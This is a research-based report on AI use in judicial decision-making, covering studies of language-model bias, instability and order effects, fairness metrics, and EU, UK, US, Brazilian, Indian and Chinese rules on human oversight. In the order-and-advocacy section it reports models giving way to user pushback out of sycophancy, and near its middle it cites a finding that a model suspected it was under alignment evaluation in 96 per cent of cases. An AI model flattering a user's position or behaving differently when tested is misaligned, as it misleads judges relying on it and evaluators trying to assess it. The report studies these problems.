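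*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides stronger evidence of rigidity. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case, but the models did not. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, reduced this rigidity only a little.

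Depending on which of the two instructions they were given, models like these would probably either hold the delay against the bookshop owner who had been in hospital or ignore the deadline. The person who writes the instruction would then have more influence over the result than either party's lawyer, and a test with only one instruction would not reveal that influence.

### Changing who the parties are

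In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models for demographic bias using 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They excluded crimes for which a detail might be legally relevant, such as bribery, where the defendant's occupation could matter. This produced 177,100 versions of the facts.

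The researchers compared each case with its own altered copies, so differences between cases could not distort the result. With the randomness setting at zero, changing an irrelevant detail altered the sentence in more than 15 per cent of cases on average. With 96 comparisons and a 10 per cent significance threshold, chance alone would produce about ten apparent biases. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at zero randomness had more than chance could plausibly explain.

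Women generally received lighter sentences where sex made a difference, and a defendant's rural household registration tended to increase the sentence where it had an effect. Both patterns match earlier research on human decisions. The models that predicted real sentences most accurately were also the most biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. But court records cannot be the only source of bias, because some models also reacted to details that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation. Random variation can hide bias, and the models with the least consistent answers showed fewer significant biases.

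Newer models in this study were no fairer than older ones, but most were small or medium-sized and did not reason through a problem before answering. A reasoning model from DeepSeek did no better. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so no court could sensibly have used them for sentencing. The study is stronger evidence that bias is common in language models than of how large that bias would be in a system good enough for courts to use.

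Liu tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, and found some biases weaker than in people. In a discrimination case, the models made a prestigious company pay roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with a human benchmark of 3 times. An expert witness's university also mattered less to the models than to people. These results are only suggestive because Liu used one invented story per bias, with about ten answers to each version. The spread of the awards may be a bigger problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

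*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that, with suitable prompts, every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. This is good evidence that the models are consistent, but it doesn't show that they are neutral. A program that gave the judges' average in every case would get a perfect score, and if judges on average punish one group too harshly, a model close to their average would too.

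An AI that only assists a judge needs similar tests. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for AI in judicial work, tests whether a model given a judgment can tell if a statement about it, such as a summary, is true. It then repeats the test after changing only the protected characteristics of the people in the case. A court could do the same with the summary of the joiner's sixty emails before letting a judge rely on it.

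### Running the same case again

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that language models can give different answers when asked the same difficult legal question repeatedly. It compares them to James Shull, a Virginia judge who tossed a coin to settle a child custody case and was permanently removed by the state's Supreme Court in 2007. The researchers summarised 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, changed the names, and asked three models which party should win, 20 times per case. With randomness set to zero, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model whose randomness the researchers could not turn down, did so on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it.

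The comparison with a coin toss is a little harsh, because one odd answer in 20 counted as instability, and human judges had disagreed about every one of these cases. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. In a free-speech case, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and each model's answer to that question varied between runs. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, expect open-ended terms such as "reasonableness" to remain difficult for AI, because applying them requires discretion.

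Still, if reruns give different answers, whoever decides which run counts can choose the winner. A court could take the majority of twenty runs to make the result steadier, but an 11–9 split would look like a firm answer unless the court published the count. Posner's objection is about accountability. In a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

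### Order, wording and better advocates

A party should not win because its argument came first. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether order affected AI judges' decisions in 15 appeals that had divided human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They used 20 model set-ups as judges, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Four AI advocates wrote the arguments for each side. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge model.

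They also tested whether the models defer to the user. They first asked each model to decide without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result, either as a fresh question or in a conversation that included the model's first answer.

| Judge model | Departs from its usual answer when rerun without arguments | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Changes its answer after an opposing argument in a fresh question | Changes its answer when the conversation includes its first answer |
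|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (reasoning) | 12% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 28% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The figures for the first three models come from the higher of the two reasoning settings that Suttle and Lillis used. Gemini's 11 per cent is not much above its ordinary variation between reruns, so order may have little effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varies less between reruns, so its 18 per cent is more likely to be a real effect of order.

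Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept its answer in most fresh questions but gave way in more than half of the conversations in which the user argued against its answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to please the user that comes from training models to be helpful. Sycophancy matters less when a model receives both parties' arguments at once, because there is no single user position to agree with. But a judge who disputes a draft in a chat may get her own opinion back and mistake it for confirmation. TriBench-Ko tests for sycophancy by adding a leading remark to a neutral question. Measuring how judges respond to AI advice requires separate trials with judges.

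The order of the evidence, like the order of the parties, can affect an AI's decision. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases and varied the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence. GPT-4o showed robust order effects, and GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker ones. Careful prompting did not reliably remove them.

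How a system receives evidence may matter more than how old the system is. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten recent models on questions outside law. Nine of the ten showed no order effect when they received all the documents in full at the start. When the models had to search for the evidence themselves, nine of the ten favoured whatever came first on the results page, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. The two set-ups differed in more than order, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, a system that reads all sixty of the joiner's emails might behave quite differently from one that searches them and opens the top few results.

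Researchers have done less to test how the wording of a question affects a legal decision. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) concludes that training on huge amounts of text does not by itself prepare models to judge the ordinary meaning of words, a common issue in disputes over contracts and statutes. Earlier research had found a system's explanations of legal terms comparable to those of human experts, but the paper points out that this research had not checked whether different prompts changed the results. One American appeal judge has already asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A judge would at least want to ask such a question in several ways before relying on the answer.

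To measure the effect of better advocacy, Suttle and Lillis assigned their AI advocates to the two sides at random. A judge model that took no notice of their skill would let each advocate win about half its cases, so the researchers measured the departure from one half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100 and the other wins 25, p is 50/200, or 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to about 0.2, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63 and just over 90 per cent of trials. The large Claude, Gemini and GPT models were at the lower end of that range, at roughly 66 to 79 per cent.

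A judge should be somewhat open to persuasion, since a judge whom no argument could move would be no use to either party. Suttle and Lillis tested whether the models responded to legal content or only to style by having an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin, so content has some effect. A low persuadability score can also be misleading. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning seemed the hardest to persuade, but it changed the winner in most cases when the presentation order changed, which suggests that it could not tell the arguments apart.

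No human judges took the same test, so it is unclear whether they would be easier or harder to sway. AI also wrote all the arguments, so the experiment does not show whether AI writing is more persuasive than a human lawyer's. It does suggest that if the bookshop used GPT-5.1 and the joiner used the older GPT-4o, the bookshop would have an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case.

Across these studies, newer and larger models give more consistent answers when the order changes, and most resist pressure better. There is no comparable evidence that they are less biased between groups. The most recent models in the legal tests date from late 2025 or early 2026, so they are well behind the models on sale in December 2026. Tests of the latest models have another weakness, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security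 Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a recent model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

### Why no tool can satisfy every fairness measure

Swapping names can reveal that a system treats two otherwise identical people differently, but not whether its mistakes fall equally on two groups whose circumstances differ, which is the main dispute about risk scores in criminal cases. Suppose a tool flags defendants it predicts will reoffend, and 50 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B go on to reoffend.

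| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong warnings | 10 | 4 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The tool is fair by two reasonable measures. In each group, it identifies 80 per cent of the reoffenders, and 80 per cent of its warnings are right. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get a wrong warning, and they may stay in jail because of it.

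Better engineering cannot remove the conflict as long as the tool makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates. Let r be the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders that the tool finds, and v the share of its warnings that are right. The tool then gives correct warnings to a share rs of the group and wrong ones to a share rs(1 − v)/v. Dividing the wrong warnings by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − r, gives the rate of wrongly flagged non-reoffenders:

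f = s × (1 − v)/v × r/(1 − r)

If s and v are the same for both groups, f can be the same only if r is too, or if the tool never gives a wrong warning or never finds a reoffender. Here s × (1 − v)/v is 0.2, so f is 0.2 × 50/50 = 20 per cent for group A and 0.2 × 20/80 = 5 per cent for group B.

A court could require the tool to wrongly flag the same share of non-reoffenders in both groups, but it would have to give up something else. If the tool still found 80 per cent of reoffenders in group B but wrongly flagged 20 per cent of non-reoffenders, it would give 16 correct warnings and 16 wrong ones, so only half of its warnings about that group would be right. If it instead wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of non-reoffenders in group A, while keeping 80 per cent of its warnings there right, it would find only 10 of that group's 50 reoffenders.

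Real tools are less accurate than this one. Dyevre cites a review in which six American pre-trial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The recorded reoffending rates may be unreliable too. If police watch group A more closely, they will catch more of its reoffenders, and the difference between the groups will look larger than it is. Better data could narrow the recorded difference, but the formula applies to whatever difference remains.

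Leaving a characteristic out of the calculation does not guarantee neutrality either. According to Dyevre, the risk tools do not use race, but they usually use age, and in American criminal data Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out sex can harm women, because a tool that scores them like men with similar records may overestimate their risk. Adding sex could make women's scores more accurate, but the tool would then fail a test that changed only the defendant's sex, which it would have passed before.

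## What limits do laws and court rules set now, and can compliance be measured?

Few legal rules set a bias or accuracy test that an AI must pass before a court may use it. Most require a human to make the decision, or at least take a real part in it. Enforcing such a rule requires a way to distinguish a judge who decided a case from one who only signed the AI's result.

### When a decision counts as automated

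Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, decisions the person explicitly consents to, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A country that wanted software to decide small claims would probably pass a law to authorise it.

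The prohibition binds courts as well as companies, but it protects only natural persons. If software alone decided the joiner's claim, the joiner could invoke Article 22, but if the bookshop were a limited company, it could not. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal prosecutions. For those, Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to ban solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention.

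The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder for a court to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a judge sign everything. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to explain it.

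The evidence in SCHUFA was that banks refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low, according to the German court that referred the dispute. By the same reasoning, a supplier's recommendation could count as the decision in a civil case if judges nearly always followed it. But the Court of Justice did not set a percentage for "strongly", and its judgment concerned lenders, so it is unclear how far the reasoning extends to a judge who receives a draft along with the whole file.

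Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, and the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would abandon the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have been unconvinced too, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among them left the change out. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament start only when Parliament has its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the member states and Parliament agree.

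The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with effect from 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation tells the person about the decision, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and allows them to contest the result. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

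Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information. Suppose the bookshop's owner trades in her own name and explains that she complained late because she was in hospital. A decision based even partly on that information could not be solely automated unless she explicitly consented or another narrow condition applied, such as a law authorising the decision for reasons of substantial public interest.

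The UK has a parallel test for police, prosecutors and criminal courts, but it covers only decisions with an adverse effect. The authority may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. A suspect, who has more to lose than the joiner, may therefore know less about an automated decision.

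### What makes human involvement meaningful

To judge whether a decision is solely automated, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a human can really influence it before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. If the human merely applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate, the decision is solely automated. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, a review that a person can request afterwards. A judge who hears an appeal against an automated order intervenes, but her review does not make the original order a human decision.

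The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applied the test to recruitment software. Most of the employers believed that their managers made the decisions, but the evidence suggested that in practice the tools made them alone. In its case study, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every applicant, but he reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

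Each decision therefore needs human involvement, and an average can hide the decisions that lacked it. A judge might study the AI's draft in every defended case but sign default judgments after only a glance. Her average reading time could look adequate even though the defendants who never replied got no human decision. Asking her would not settle the matter either. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight, but the employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said they checked.

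The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, offers more practical guidance. Its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives organisations questions to ask about the people who review an algorithm's output, including whether they have or can get more information than the algorithm, whether they can correct its data, and in what ways they can go against it. The authority says a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to decide which facts matter. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when a human would see that he had been to the dentist.

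The question about information is useful for courts because an inspector can answer it without judging anyone's state of mind. A judge who receives only the one-page summary of the joiner's sixty emails has less information than the system that wrote it, so she can't notice the complaint it leaves out, however carefully she reads. The authority also warns that a precise score can make people distrust their own impressions, which are harder to explain. Its questions also cover workload, timing, training and monitoring, but it says they are not a checklist and that the assessment depends on the circumstances of each case.

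The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, judges human oversight by its results. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" if active human involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The EDPS adds that reviewers who can override a system may avoid doing so because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to apply effective oversight. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers formally made the custody decisions but frequently followed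 the tool.

The EDPS was not interpreting the law, and its definition would produce odd results as a legal test. Suppose the AI's draft in the joiner's case is correct, and the judge reads every email, checks the law and agrees with it. Her review improved nothing, so it would not be meaningful in the EDPS's sense, though it would easily pass the ICO's test. Her review should be judged by whether she would have noticed a mistake, and a single case with a correct draft is not enough to establish that.

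### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if the supplier intends it to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The class also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A court that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

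These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include court tools. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

Even then, some tools will be exempt. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, check past decisions for patterns, or do a preparatory task. Putting the joiner's emails in date order easily qualifies. A supplier could also describe summarising them as preparatory, although a summary can change the outcome. The supplier makes the initial assessment and has to document it, so the documents may describe what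 the supplier hopes the tool will do. Courts could test whether a summary affects outcomes by comparing the results judges reach with and without it.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if it falls within one of the listed uses, so a score that a court uses to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend could not be exempted as a preparatory task. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned predictions that someone will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity, so risk scores could still be allowed in an actual prosecution.

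An inspector would look for a breach of Article 14 mostly in the product, by checking whether the override function works, whether the instructions describe known weaknesses, and whether the system keeps logs. These checks would not prove that a judge ever uses the override. A court could buy a compliant system and then give each judge ninety seconds per case. To detect this, an inspector would have to examine whether the court met its own duties, but the Act forbids market surveillance authorities to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

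### Rules for judges and arbitrators

Rules written for adjudication tend to be blunter. California's Senate passed SB 574 in January 2026, and the governor signed it on 30 September. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties first and, as far as practical, let them comment. Because the law has no urgency clause or special start date, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

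This may be a serious obstacle to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, because the AI drafts awards and a human only reviews them. The law firm Reed Smith concluded in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) that an earlier version of the bill would have kept the tool out of arbitrations based in California, and the ban on delegation remains. The association opposed the bill. The new section contains no penalty for arbitrators and does not define delegation. A losing party would probably have to ask a court to set aside the award and prove from drafts, prompts or editing records that the AI made part of the decision. The arbitrator or the supplier would usually hold those records.

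SB 574 originally covered judges more directly. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) analysed a version that would have made judges disclose whether they, or anyone helping to research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. Legislators replaced that duty with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard on judges' use of AI. That standard says judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material and should consider disclosing its use in content for the public, so a judge could still use AI to help with a ruling without disclosing it. Lawyers will have to disclose AI use in every document they submit to a court. The committee noted that the Los Angeles County Superior Court was already testing an AI clerk for judges.

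The administrative office of the US federal courts issued interim guidance in July 2025 that warns against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and leaves detailed policy to individual courts. That same month, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that staff had used AI to draft. Lawyers in the cases had found errors in them. False quotations are good evidence that nobody checked a draft, but the text of a well-written ruling would not show that the judge never considered it.

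Brazil has gone further in requiring records. Its National Council of Justice, which supervises most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. Judges may use generative AI to help with drafting but not as an autonomous decision-maker, and they remain fully responsible. A judge can choose whether to mention the AI's help in the ruling, but the court's internal system must record it automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The resolution bans tools whose results humans cannot review and tools that assess people's personality or behaviour to predict reoffending as a basis for judicial decisions. France's data protection law similarly forbids basing a court decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates their personality.

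In India, the Kerala High Court adopted a policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges and staff may use only approved AI tools, and may not use them to reach findings or decide on relief, orders or judgments. Courts must keep a detailed record of every use, including the tool and how a human verified its output. Breaching the policy can lead to disciplinary action. If courts keep these records honestly, an inspector could see which cases involved AI without interviewing anyone. But no court system would log a judge pasting emails from a case into a chatbot on a private phone.

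In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court published an opinion that bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. AI outputs serve only as a reference, judges are responsible for their decisions, and users may stop using a tool at any time. But the opinion also supports software that warns when a ruling deviates from those in similar cases. Judges remain free to ignore the AI, but they may be less willing to if their superiors receive a warning each time they depart from the usual result. The number of warnings would measure conformity, and a court that tried to keep that number low would weaken human control.

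UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. They set out fifteen principles, including auditability and human oversight. They are not legally binding, but a national court could adopt them as its own rules.

### What an inspector could check

The table sets out what evidence each rule could use. Some of the measurements are possible without being compulsory.

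| Rule | Limit | Measurable element | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with serious effects, subject to exceptions | How often the outcome follows the score or draft | Data protection authorities, except for courts' judicial work |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | People must be able to oversee and override high-risk systems | A working override, instructions and logs | National market surveillance authorities, without interfering in judicial work |
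| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Safeguards apply unless a human is meaningfully involved | Which material the reviewer opened, and any changes made | The ICO, except for courts' judicial work |
| California's SB 574 (from January 2027) | Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI | Prompts, drafts, edits and disclosures | A court, if a party challenges the award |
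| US federal interim guidance | Advises against delegating core judicial functions | Unverified citations and quotations | Individual courts; in practice, often the parties |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | AI may not decide autonomously | Automatic records of AI-assisted drafting | The courts and the National Council of Justice |
| Kerala High Court policy | No AI use for findings, relief, orders or judgments | Records of each use and its verification | The High Court, through discipline |
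| China's 2022 opinion | AI may not replace the judge | Whether judges can and do decline the tool | Higher courts |
| UNESCO guidelines | Recommend human oversight | Audit results, where a court carries out audits | Nobody, unless a court adopts them |

The most serious gap is that EU and UK law bar data protection authorities, which have developed the most detailed tests of human involvement, from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. This restriction is justified because a regulator that could examine how a judge reached her decision could also pressure her. The judiciary must therefore check compliance itself or leave that to the parties. A losing party sees the judgment but usually not the logs, so it may have no way of knowing there were grounds for appeal.

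None of these rules sets a numerical standard for the quality of human control, such as a minimum share of AI errors that a judge must catch, a maximum rate of agreement with the AI or a minimum reading time. The AI Act contains a few figures, but none measures how well a person reviews the AI's output. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Users of high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Suppliers must declare how accurate the system itself is, but the Act sets no general minimum.

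The ICO came close to a measurable test in 2019. It suggested that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions might then count as solely automated (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). But the ICO did not specify what rate of agreement counted as routine, and agreement alone was not enough for a breach.

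UK ministers could now set a figure without a new Act. With Parliament's approval, they can make regulations under the 2025 Act that describe cases in which there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement. They could, for instance, specify that human involvement is not meaningful if the reviewer never opened the evidence. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects courts will have to take the code into account in relevant proceedings. When the firm wrote in August 2026, even the guidance meant to inform the code was still a draft.

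### The case for open standards

Legislators may have good reasons for preferring words such as "meaningful" to numbers. Courts already work with open standards. Judges generally refuse, for example, to turn proof beyond reasonable doubt into a percentage. "Meaningful involvement" can likewise require more when a defendant may go to prison than when a joiner claims 4,000 euros, whereas a single number would be too strict for the joiner's case or too lax for the criminal one. An open standard can also still apply when technology changes. Legislators did not have draft judgments by language models in mind when they wrote Article 22, yet the Court of Justice's phrase "draws strongly" arguably covers them.

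Compliance figures can also mislead. If a judge changes two of every hundred AI drafts, she may have caught every mistake or missed eighteen others. Requiring her to change at least five would push her to alter correct drafts, and a minimum reading time would encourage her to leave the file open without reading it. A quota would also raise a problem for judicial independence, because a judge at risk of missing it would have a reason to disagree with the AI that was unrelated to the case.

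These are strong objections to letting one figure decide whether a judge has done her job, but weaker objections to collecting figures at all. The employers in the ICO's study could sincerely believe they met an open-ended standard because nobody had compared what their managers read with what they decided. A court can keep the word "meaningful" in its rules and still record whether the judge opened the sixty emails before she signed.

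Open standards also depend on someone bringing a case. The meaning of "reasonable doubt" developed through appeals by defendants who knew what had happened at their trials. The joiner cannot argue that a judge's involvement was meaningless if the court never reveals that an AI wrote the draft. Brazil's automatic records and Kerala's usage logs could provide evidence of AI use, but only if the parties, or an auditor acting for them, may see it.

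## Does a judge keep control when an AI advises?

Laws that require a human decision rest on the assumption that a judge who receives AI advice will still judge the case herself. Some legal scholars think that automation bias will often lead her, over time, to approve the advice without scrutinizing it, and that this can be worse than openly letting the machine decide.

One argument that judges may lose control is that people stop checking carefully when they rarely find mistakes, as happens with a system that is usually right. This seems to happen faster when the system appears capable and the reviewer has other work to do, as most judges do. Reviewers also tend to imagine that the system reasons as they do, so they may look for the slips a tired colleague would make and overlook an invented precedent. When courts use AI for jobs that people do badly, such as searching thousands of pages,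 people are also bad at noticing the AI's mistakes.

How an AI adviser compares with full automation depends on how the people using it behave. A court that would not let a program decide claims alone may accept it as an assistant because it expects a judge to check the program's work. If the judge doesn't really check, the parties get decisions from a system the court didn't trust to make them, and the judge takes the blame for its mistakes.

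Time pressure could have the same effect on a conscientious judge. In the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), Vos argued that AI will be able to produce advice much faster than judges can check it. He predicted that economic and time pressures will inevitably lead a judge facing 1,000 decisions to approve the machine's recommendations. Reading 1,000 drafts at fifteen minutes each would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

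Lord Sales fears that judges will lose the ability to check AI's work, as well as the time. In the speech that Hilborne reported, he warned that if machines increasingly do judges' research, analysis and writing, critical faculties "will atrophy". Courts could then require a human to check every AI judgment while removing the work that teaches people how to check. A junior lawyer learns by reading fifty cases and gradually seeing which ones matter, or by drafting a note and having a senior colleague criticise it.

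These are predictions, and most research on skill loss has involved pilots, drivers and clinicians. More direct evidence exists on how judges respond to risk scores, one kind of AI advice.

### Two randomised trials

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pre-trial risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge received the PSA in a random half of cases, and defendants didn't know whether the judge had received it in theirs.

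The first report on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It found hints that the score prevented some needlessly harsh decisions for women and encouraged stricter ones for men it rated as risky. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) then examined the effect on mistakes, using an updated set of 1,891 first arrests.

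A larger trial in four Utah counties covered 9,855 cases. Judges there made the first bail decision from files alone, with no hearing and no arguments from either side (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). The table compares the judges' decisions in both trials with the PSA's recommendations.

| Trial | Did the judge see the score? | Decision matched the recommendation | Judge was more lenient | Judge was harsher |
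|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | No | 69.9% | 20.7% | 9.4% |
| Dane County | Yes | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| Utah | No | 42.3% | 5.0% | 52.7% |
| Utah | Yes | 48.3% | 5.6% | 46.1% |

In the Dane County cases, the judge agreed with the AI about 75 per cent of the time when shown its score and 70 per cent of the time when not shown it. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that showing the score raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way. A high rate of agreement, which the ICO once suggested monitoring, can therefore reflect little more than the human and the machine reaching the same answer in easy cases.

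Counting the judge's mistakes is harder than counting agreements, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble after a simple release. Random assignment helps because it makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so each contains about the same share of people who would cause no trouble if released. Suppose the judge releases 60 such people in every 100 cases without the score, and 57 with it. Three more people in every 100 must then have received cash bail unnecessarily in the group with the score, although nobody can identify them.

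Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. The score on its own would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who didn't need it. This was especially clear for non-white defendants. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same inputs. But Llama 3 is now an old model and had no other information about the case, so its poor result is weak evidence of what a current system could do with a full file. The analysis covers only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

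In Utah, judges imposed cash bail on more than 70 per cent of the people for whom the PSA recommended release, even with the recommendation in front of them. They reviewed a few documents on a screen and heard from nobody, conditions that seem likely to encourage rubber-stamping. Seeing the recommendation raised the release rate in this group from about 20 to 28 per cent. Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary bail is. In the analysis by Imai and colleagues, as the harm assigned to bail rises, decisions made with the score are better than those made without it under a wider range of assumptions.

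### Sentencing in Virginia

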